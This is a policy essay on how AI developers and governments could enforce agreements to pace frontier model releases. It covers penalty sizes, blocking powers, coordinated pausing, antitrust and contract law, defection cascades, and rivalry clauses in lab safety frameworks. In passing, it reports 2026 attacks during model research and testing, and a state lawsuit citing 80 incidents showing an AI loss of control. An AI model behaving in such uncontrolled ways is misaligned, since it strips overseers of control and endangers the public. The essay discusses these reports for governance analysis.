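A government can directly take away the gain from releasing a forbidden model by keeping it off the market. Suppose a developer openly releases its model three months early and the extra $10 billion arrives evenly over those 13 weeks. If the government stops sales after two weeks, the developer keeps about $1.5 billion. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, $1.95 billion for a company with sales of $65 billion, would then be enough to deter it. Blocking is less effective against secret breaches, because a government can't block a model it doesn't know about. If half of them go undetected, blocking only lowers the fine needed for deterrence from $20 billion to $11.5 billion.

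Governments can act within two weeks. Observer reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, within days of their release to a small group of organisations. The department restored access three weeks later. Officials could move this quickly because they had broad discretion, which also made the rules hard to predict. Hassabis said the improvised handling convinced him that Washington needed a permanent body.

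A formal review before release can be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without a completed evaluation just by waiting for an understaffed agency to miss its deadline.

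A block on sales also doesn't affect a model that its developer uses only in-house. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer 2026 attacks all happened during research and testing, before the models were on sale. Internal use would also give a defector the largest advantage from a model that speeds up research.

### Amodei's principles and the AI Futures Project's options

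Anthropic's proposals changed on this point during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against overly broad powers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that an agency could withdraw a released model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

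The five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise them. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
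- A government agency or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block any release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every developer would admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build its successor.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

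Amodei prefers the fifth principle to limits on computing power. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and he does not say what they should be. He wants the rules to be mandatory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea the same day, writing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

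Under the second and fifth principles, the power to block a model depends on its danger, not on whether its developer broke a promise. If one of the six developers released a model three months early and the agency considered it safe, the agency would have no reason to block it. To support a pacing agreement, the law would also have to let the agency block a model because its developer broke the agreed timetable. A breach would be easier to judge than danger, since an inspector can check dates and computing records.

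Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose rules that rely more on such records. They suggest four ways for the US government to slow down American developers:

- It could temporarily forbid any improvement in frontier capabilities, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to run models.
- It could require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for secret work on capabilities.
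- It could let them use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate AI research.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors enforce it.

They would start with the simplest measures and choose either the second or the third. They consider the risk limit the best of the four in principle, but the hardest to carry out well. Even a 1% risk each month adds up to 11% in a year. A developer would find it harder to argue its way out of the second option, because an auditor can check a share of computing power much more objectively than an estimate of extinction risk.

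### Too weak, or a gift to the leading companies?

Several critics thought Amodei's principles would not stop the most dangerous developments. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the principles would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models one by one would fail because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

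Bullock agreed with many of the principles but doubted that Anthropic would support them in Congress. According to Common Dreams, the only bill its lobbyists had promoted would override some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models and asks what would happen after a bad result. He also fears that a company could easily write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little.

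Other critics fear that the rules would protect the largest companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei's plan depends entirely on a regulator that nobody supervises, and that rich companies would write the rules to keep others out. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a related argument in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, before the principles appeared. He doubts that one licensing body could handle all the risks of AI or resist political pressure, and he thinks it would concentrate too much power.

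Applying the rules only to frontier companies spares small developers most of the cost, but a newcomer reaching the frontier would face the full requirements just as it became a threat to the leaders. A narrow power to enforce published timetables would give a regulator less room for favouritism than a general power to decide which models are safe.

### Pausing together when one model fails a test

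The agreements discussed so far mostly fix a waiting period in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause that starts when a test reveals a dangerous ability. Suppose one of the six developers finds that its new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. It stops training that model and others like it, and publishes no research on them. The other five learn of the result and also stop work on similar models. The developers then study the dangerous ability, prepare safeguards, and resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

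When a developer reports a bad result, its rivals stop too, so it loses less ground than it would by pausing alone and is less tempted to hide the result. But a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause, so someone independent should run the tests.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with each other. In the third, each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when any developer's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the pause. The table shows what a developer faces if it keeps working, and Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

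| Version | Developer that joined | Developer that never joined | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | public criticism | public criticism | little |
| Contract among developers | a lawsuit, or a lost deposit if the contract includes one | no penalty | considerable |
| Contracts with one auditor | a dispute with the auditor, which can tell the others | no penalty, though customers can see that it has no auditor | lower, but uncertain |
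| Legal requirement | the penalty in the law | the same penalty | none |

The second version has the clearest private penalty but also the greatest legal risk. Only the fourth covers developers that refuse to join, provided they operate where the law applies.

### Why an enforceable pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, and these per se violations include agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output.

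A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products. The central difficulty, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), is that the features an effective pause needs (firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for defection) also prove to a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A $20 billion deposit would therefore be strong evidence for a prosecutor. A joint refusal to supply a defector with chips would raise a separate problem, because American courts have condemned some boycotts by competitors outright.

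The safety argument may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because it thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, class actions and triple damages. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $2 billion, the signatories would owe $6 billion.

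The European Commission can also fine a cartel member up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or $6.5 billion for the company with $65 billion in sales. That limit is more than three times the AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models. A developer could therefore face a larger fine for keeping an unlawful pacing agreement than for breaking the EU's safety rules for such models.

The law firm Holland & Knight notes that courts would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. That is probably true, but such companies would have made no enforceable promise about timing. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AI that surpasses people at most valuable work, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but Felstead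 notes that the rival would presumably have to agree to accept its help, which could turn the promise into an unlawful agreement.

### What the existing exemptions cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason in antitrust cases. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Developers could probably use the act to design safety tests together, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

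Congress created a different exemption in 2015, when it let companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar rule for the risks of frontier models. The draft protects the exchange of information and assistance, which would help signatories discover a breach, but it doesn't mention an agreement to hold back a product.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned agreement. A favourable answer would make prosecution unlikely, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

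### When a contract penalty is too large to enforce

Contract law can make a deposit unenforceable even if the agreement is lawful. American courts enforce a sum fixed in advance for a breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they reject a larger sum as a penalty. Suppose $7 billion of the defector's $10 billion gain comes from the other five developers' customers. A court might let the five keep $7 billion. It would probably reject $20 billion, because the extra money is meant to make up for undiscovered breaches. At p = 1/2, a deposit of $7 billion deters a gain of only $3.5 billion.

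English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time. Signatories that chose English law could argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing an AI disaster, but a court would still strike down a sum out of all proportion to that interest.

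The contract could instead let any developer release early in return for $20 billion. A payment for using an option is not a penalty for a breach, although courts may consider what the payment does rather than what the contract calls it. But executives might then come to treat early release as an expensive but legitimate purchase, as the parents in Haifa may have treated lateness.

A court would also be unlikely to enforce an agreement that broke antitrust law. A defector might sue to recover its deposit, arguing that the whole agreement was illegal.

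### Should Congress exempt pacing agreements?

The case for an exemption is that if developers are not allowed to agree to pause together, each has to choose between racing and giving up its lead. Legal uncertainty may stop them from agreeing even if a court would have allowed it. Getting a model three months late harms customers, but that harm is small compared with even a modest chance of catastrophe.

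The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, objects that the leading companies would profit from slowing down together, because they could cut their enormous spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It also cites American railway cartels as a troubling precedent for outside inspection. They lobbied for laws that required every company to publish its rates, so that members couldn't secretly undercut each other. Evaluators who check that no AI company is moving too fast could have the same effect.

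This objection is strongest against a broad exemption that would let developers discuss prices or divide up customers. It is weaker against permission to delay models that fail an independent safety test, as long as the permission expires and the companies don't choose the evaluator. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

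A narrow exemption would still leave the six developers exposed to a seventh that never signed. If Congress required the pause by law instead, developers could obey it without making an agreement, and the seventh would have to pause too.

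## Whether one defection spreads to the other developers

If one of the six developers breaks the commitment despite the penalty, the other five have to decide again whether to keep it. They may all keep it, or the breach may start a cascade, in which one defection leads other signatories to defect.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied decisions of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Most professional hockey players at the time played without helmets. Many thought this was foolish but feared a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and one player said nobody would mind if the league made helmets mandatory. Schelling showed that when a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it, the same group can settle into either making it or not making it.

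In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had instead had a threshold of 2, one person would have broken a window and nobody would have joined in.

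If six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, meaning the number of others that must break the commitment before they do, all six will break it, one after another. Raising the second developer's threshold from 1 to 2 would stop the cascade after one breach, because the other five would then each wait for at least two. If instead the last developer would never defect, the other five still would. An observer who saw all six defect might conclude that none had ever meant to keep its promise, although five would have kept it if the first had.

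### The penalty needed to contain a breach

A penalty raises the thresholds. In the invented example, the gain from defecting first is $10 billion, and a penalty of $20 billion deters it if there is an even chance that the defector has to pay (p = 1/2). Now let each rival's breach add $3 billion to the temptation, because a developer that keeps waiting falls further behind. With k rivals already in breach, the penalty S, in billions of dollars, must satisfy

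p·S ≥ 10 + 3k.

The table extends the invented example and comes from neither Schelling nor Granovetter. Its last column adds a 5% chance that a complying signatory has to pay by mistake.

| Rivals already in breach | Temptation for the next developer | Smallest penalty that deters it | The same, with 5% mistaken findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| 1 | $13 billion | $26 billion | $29 billion |
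| 2 | $16 billion | $32 billion | $36 billion |
| 3 | $19 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion |
| 5 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $56 billion |

With a $20 billion penalty, every developer has a threshold of 1, so none wants to defect first, but a single breach leads all the others to defect. That first breach can still happen because one developer may have more to gain than the others thought, or may think it won't be caught. Keeping one breach from spreading takes a penalty of $26 billion, and keeping two from spreading takes $32 billion.

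The penalty can rise only as far as honest signatories will accept, since they could be penalized by mistake. With a 5% rate of mistaken findings, they would accept at most $40 billion, which is enough to stop defection from spreading after two breaches but not after three. They could also agree on a penalty that starts at $22 billion and rises to $29 billion after the first breach. A complying developer would then risk the larger penalty only if another developer had already broken the agreement.

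### Does a breach make the next one more tempting?

If defecting first earns more than defecting later, the temptation to defect falls after the first breach. Suppose the first defector takes some customers from the developers that are still waiting, so each of them earns $2.3 billion a quarter instead of $3 billion. A second defector has to share the early market, so it earns $7.3 billion instead of the $13 billion the first defector earned alone. Its temptation is therefore $5 billion, half the first defector's, and the original $20 billion penalty is twice what is needed to deter it.

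This changes if waiting could make a developer lose the whole race. If winning is worth $1 trillion, each tenth of a percentage point in the chance of winning is worth $1 billion. The second developer's temptation rises from $5 billion to $13 billion if it thinks that waiting now lowers its chance of winning by an extra 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a nervous board could easily believe it is real.

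A promise to delay a release for a few months is probably closer to the case where the temptation falls, because the main gain from defecting is early sales, the first defector has already taken many of them, and past leads have faded within weeks. A promise to slow down AI research is closer to the case where it rises, since the defector's better models may help it pull away. The effect also depends on which developer breaks the promise. A developer in last place may only catch up with the others, but if the leader defects, all five others fall further behind.

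The other developers also learn from the first case how likely the authority is to enforce the penalty. If they initially think it equally likely to be firm, punishing 80% of breaches, or weak, punishing 20%, then p is one half. If the authority lets the first defector off, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it is firm to 20%, which lowers p to 32%. The $20 billion penalty then deters only temptations of up to $6.4 billion. If the authority punishes the first defector, p rises to 68% and the same penalty deters temptations of up to $13.6 billion, which is enough to stop the second developer even if its temptation has risen to $13 billion. Punishing the first defector promptly can therefore do as much to prevent a cascade as increasing the penalty.

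### People who cooperate if others do

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured how people respond to others' cooperation. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless answer could cost money.

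Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose to about half of their tokens, then gave less as those contributions rose further. The rest showed no clear pattern. If the heads of six developers resembled a random sample of these students, the chance that at least one would defect whatever the others did would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Students playing once for small sums are a poor guide to the proportions among companies, but the risk of a defection like this is why an agreement has to be able to survive one defector.

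Most of the conditional cooperators also gave a little less than the others' average. In a repeated game, this can make contributions fall gradually. If every member gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 20 tokens to fewer than 7 after five rounds, without anyone openly defecting. Developers could similarly weaken their safety tests a little at a time, defending each test as comparable to a rival's.

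Cascades can also be deliberate. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori modelled a community whose members meet in changing pairs and know only what happened in their own meetings. Each member cooperates until someone cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. If six players meet in three random pairs each round and one of them starts cheating, a second switches to cheating after the first round, and there is a 64% chance that all six have switched by the end of the third.

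The prospect of this collapse deters patient players from cheating. However, one mistake can end cooperation across the whole community. A player who has just been cheated may also not want to speed up the collapse by cheating others, so Kandori had to assume that players lose enough by cooperating with a cheat to make cheating the better choice.

Kandori found that communities can do much better if each player carries a label showing whether they recently cheated. Innocent players then punish only the guilty and continue to cooperate with each other, and a guilty player becomes innocent again after a fixed number of rounds. AI developers could use such labels more easily than the strangers in Kandori's model, because everybody knows who committed an open breach.

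### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have already made their promises conditional on their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to the world and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

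This gives OpenAI a threshold of 1, but it has promised to lower its safeguards only part of the way to the defector's level. If every developer followed the same rule, the others would all keep stronger safeguards than the first defector. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whose safeguards are stronger. Its safety advisory group also considers the risk from rivals' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not apply the conditions about confirmation and disclosure to that step. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard in response to a rival's breach without announcing it.

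Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause was written to prevent a race to the bottom, but it could give a developer a respectable reason to join one. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The clause may change, however, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

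OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53, states that the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That sentence makes no exception for what rivals do, so California could in principle enforce it even after a rival breaks its own commitment. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and the state can fine it at most $1 million per violation.

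Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, without waiting for a rival to break a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

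Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Because it published the change to its commitment, Anthropic withdrew from part of its promise rather than defecting. The change also shows that the fear that defection will spread can weaken a commitment before any developer has broken one.

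The July 2026 version of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay its models until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can.
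- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Neither applies when a close rival is careless, which is the situation after a first breach. The promise to match careful competitors also lapses when evidence of their care is missing. If each of five competitors has a 95% chance of producing convincing evidence, independently of the others, the chance that all five can is only 77%. Outside evaluators could therefore keep this promise in force more often by helping to supply the evidence. Anthropic can still pause when none of the commitments requires it, as it made clear in April 2026, and under its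 policy it would strongly consider doing so.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had the loosest wording. The company said that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under this wording, Google DeepMind could relax its commitments if rivals had never made similar ones, even if no rival had broken a promise.

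Critics of Anthropic's policy change argued that the old policy had read like an unconditional promise, and that the company could have openly included a condition about rivals. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if others didn't adopt similar commitments. Both sides are right about the text, but a developer's promise gives its rivals little reason to hold back if the developer can drop it whenever those rivals look threatening.

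Felstead sees another problem with the argument that careful developers must not fall behind. Each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it should keep going. If all six developers reason like this, they will all race, each citing safety as its reason. The claim that a lone pause achieves little is more convincing, but it is a better argument for a promise that lapses, with evidence and notice, once a rival has broken its word than for dropping the promise in advance.

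There is little evidence on whether breaches spread between AI developers in practice. A few weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Nothing shows that OpenAI was following Google. It said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model, and two days later it published a report for its more capable o3 model.

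### Restraint can spread too

Thresholds also affect whether restraint spreads. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Its letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Every lab had a threshold above 0, so none would pause until at least one other had.

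In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed with the same pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had announced its arrangement with METR a month earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on the task, OpenAI's evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

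Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he is not neutral about its influence, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. The newsletter thezvi points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which also encourages its rivals to go faster.

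OpenAI had reasons to admit evaluators besides Anthropic's example. It had just been through the Hugging Face breach, and it said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. In the same week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. It is impossible to tell how much Anthropic's example added to this pressure.

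The pledge was also easy to match, because hosting an evaluator on site doesn't keep a finished model off the market. There is less evidence that restraint spreads when it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic described its decision as unrelated to any safety incident. Neither company presented its delay as a response to the other's.

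These delays show that a developer will sometimes hold back even when no other developer has promised to. But OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. To help create a common measure of progress, it published its models' scores for perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the scores, and that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks they are hard to compare between labs. A developer that wants to match its rivals' restraint needs better information than these scores.

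### Keeping a breach to one developer

Governments face a similar problem with treaties. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a country especially harmed by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. The other members can unanimously agree to suspend it towards the offender alone. If one member's breach radically changes the position of every other member, each of them may suspend its own obligations. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. The convention doesn't apply to companies, but a pacing pledge resembles a disarmament treaty in this respect. Signatories that want to avoid a cascade therefore need to write a narrower rule than this last one into their agreement.

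The narrowest rule penalises only the defector. A trustee takes its deposit or a supplier cuts off its chips, while the other five keep waiting. They don't have to punish it by releasing untested models themselves, as they would under a trigger strategy. This prevents retaliation from spreading the breach, but it doesn't reduce their fear of falling behind unless the penalty also slows the defector. A developer with its own data centres and plenty of cash might pay and carry on, and the other five would be as tempted to defect as before.

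Penalties can also start small. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the successful ones usually punished a first or minor offence lightly and became stricter if the offender continued. A small fine reminds the offender that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying the rules. In one Japanese village, many households entered the common land before opening day to cut poles for their vegetables, because they would otherwise have lost the crop. The village required only a donation to the school, and the rules remained in force.

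Ostrom's villagers gained little from a single offence and would need the commons again next year, whereas a developer may need only one offence to get what it wants. If the penalty is $2 billion for a first early release and $20 billion for a second, the first release has an expected cost of $1 billion and brings in $10 billion. The penalty should therefore depend on how serious the breach is, not on how many came before it. A late report might cost a few million dollars, while an early release would incur the full penalty the first time.

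Many commercial contracts give a party 30 days to fix a breach before the other side can end the agreement. A similar period would suit a missing safety report or a dispute about what "release" means. An honest developer would have time to correct its mistake, and the others would know not to treat it as a defection. The rule would work poorly for an actual release. On the invented figures, a developer that sells a model for two weeks before withdrawing it brings in about $1.5 billion, and it could do the same with its next model. It also cannot take back model weights that people have downloaded. A cure period for releases would at least have to make the developer hand over what it earned.

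Signatories could also promise to keep complying for a fixed period after a breach, say 30 days, while evaluators establish the facts and the penalty takes effect. Each of the five would then know that the other four were still complying, so none would have to fear being the last to react. The promise needs its own penalty, because it would not by itself make a second defection during those 30 days any less profitable.

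A fixed period can also become too long. By Gan's figures, a follower seven weeks behind would need more than 30 days to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than 30 days a year later. The agreement would have to shorten the period as computing power grew, or let it end early if evaluators reported that the defector was about to overtake.

### How many have to stay

A minimum-participation clause states how many signatories must remain for the agreement to bind anyone. Schelling's theory suggests how to choose the number. He looked for the smallest group whose members do better by holding back together than they would if nobody held back, even though outsiders take advantage of them. In the invented example, suppose every breach costs each of the waiting developers $0.7 billion a quarter:

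| Developers still waiting | Earnings of each per quarter | Better than a race of all six, at $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3.0 billion | yes |
| 5 | $2.3 billion | yes |
| 4 | $1.6 billion | yes |
| 3 | $0.9 billion | no |

The smallest such group has four members. With the minimum set at four, the agreement survives two breaches and ends with the third, so no developer has to fear being almost the only one still waiting. The developers could instead set the minimum in computing power, because losing the largest of the six would weaken the agreement more than losing the smallest. The Montreal Protocol used both kinds of minimum. It took effect only after at least 11 countries with about two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined.

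Containing a breach this way makes the first one more likely. If the minimum is six, any breach ends the agreement, and the defector loses everything it would have earned from the others' restraint in later quarters. If the minimum is four, the first defector can expect the others to keep waiting, so only the penalty deters it. A low minimum is therefore safe only if the penalty is large enough to prevent the first breach on its own.

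The other developers can recover some of this deterrence by setting terms for a defector's return. A defector that can never come back has no reason to stop, and the others then face a permanent rival outside the agreement. In Kandori's model, guilty players regain their good standing by accepting punishment for a fixed time. A developer might return by withdrawing the model, handing over its profits, admitting evaluators and waiting an extra three months before its next release.

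A defector has to pay more to rejoin than it gained by defecting. If it can earn an extra $10 billion, pay back $5 billion and soon be a member in good standing again, the other developers will see that breaking the promise and apologising is profitable. If half of all defections go undiscovered, even paying back the full $10 billion is too little to deter them. No offer of readmission will attract a developer that expects to win the race permanently before it needs the others again.

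### When the defector never signed

None of these measures affects a developer outside the agreement, which has no deposit to lose, no breach to cure and no membership to recover. A seventh developer that races from the start affects the signatories much as a first breach would. If it adds $3 billion to each signatory's temptation, the penalty has to be $26 billion to deter a first breach by a signatory, and $32 billion if the agreement is also to survive one. An outsider seven months behind the frontier, as Chinese developers have been on average, would add less temptation than one level with the leaders.

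The conduct of a developer that has signed nothing can also release a signatory from its promises. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires evidence about every competitor with highly capable models, signatory or not. OpenAI's clause likewise covers any frontier developer. Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, so six signatories could reach different conclusions about the same outsider.

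A shared rule would be more stable. The agreement could state that the waiting period for a type of model ends when an outsider releases one with the same dangerous ability and independent evaluators confirm that it has that ability. The six would then stop waiting on the same day without anyone breaking a promise, and their other commitments would remain in force. But an outsider could end the waiting period at will by releasing such a model, and the rule would release the signatories just when the danger had increased.

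Governments have sometimes preserved an agreement by protecting the members that an outsider threatened most. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Japan and South Korea had the industry to build their own weapons and an obvious reason to do so, but neither left the treaty over the next two decades. An important reason is that the United States had promised to defend them, which made staying in the treaty less risky. A government could similarly protect AI developers by giving public contracts or computing power to the signatories that lose the most customers to an outsider. This would make up for lost sales, but it would do little to keep a developer in the agreement if it believes the outsider is about to win the race.
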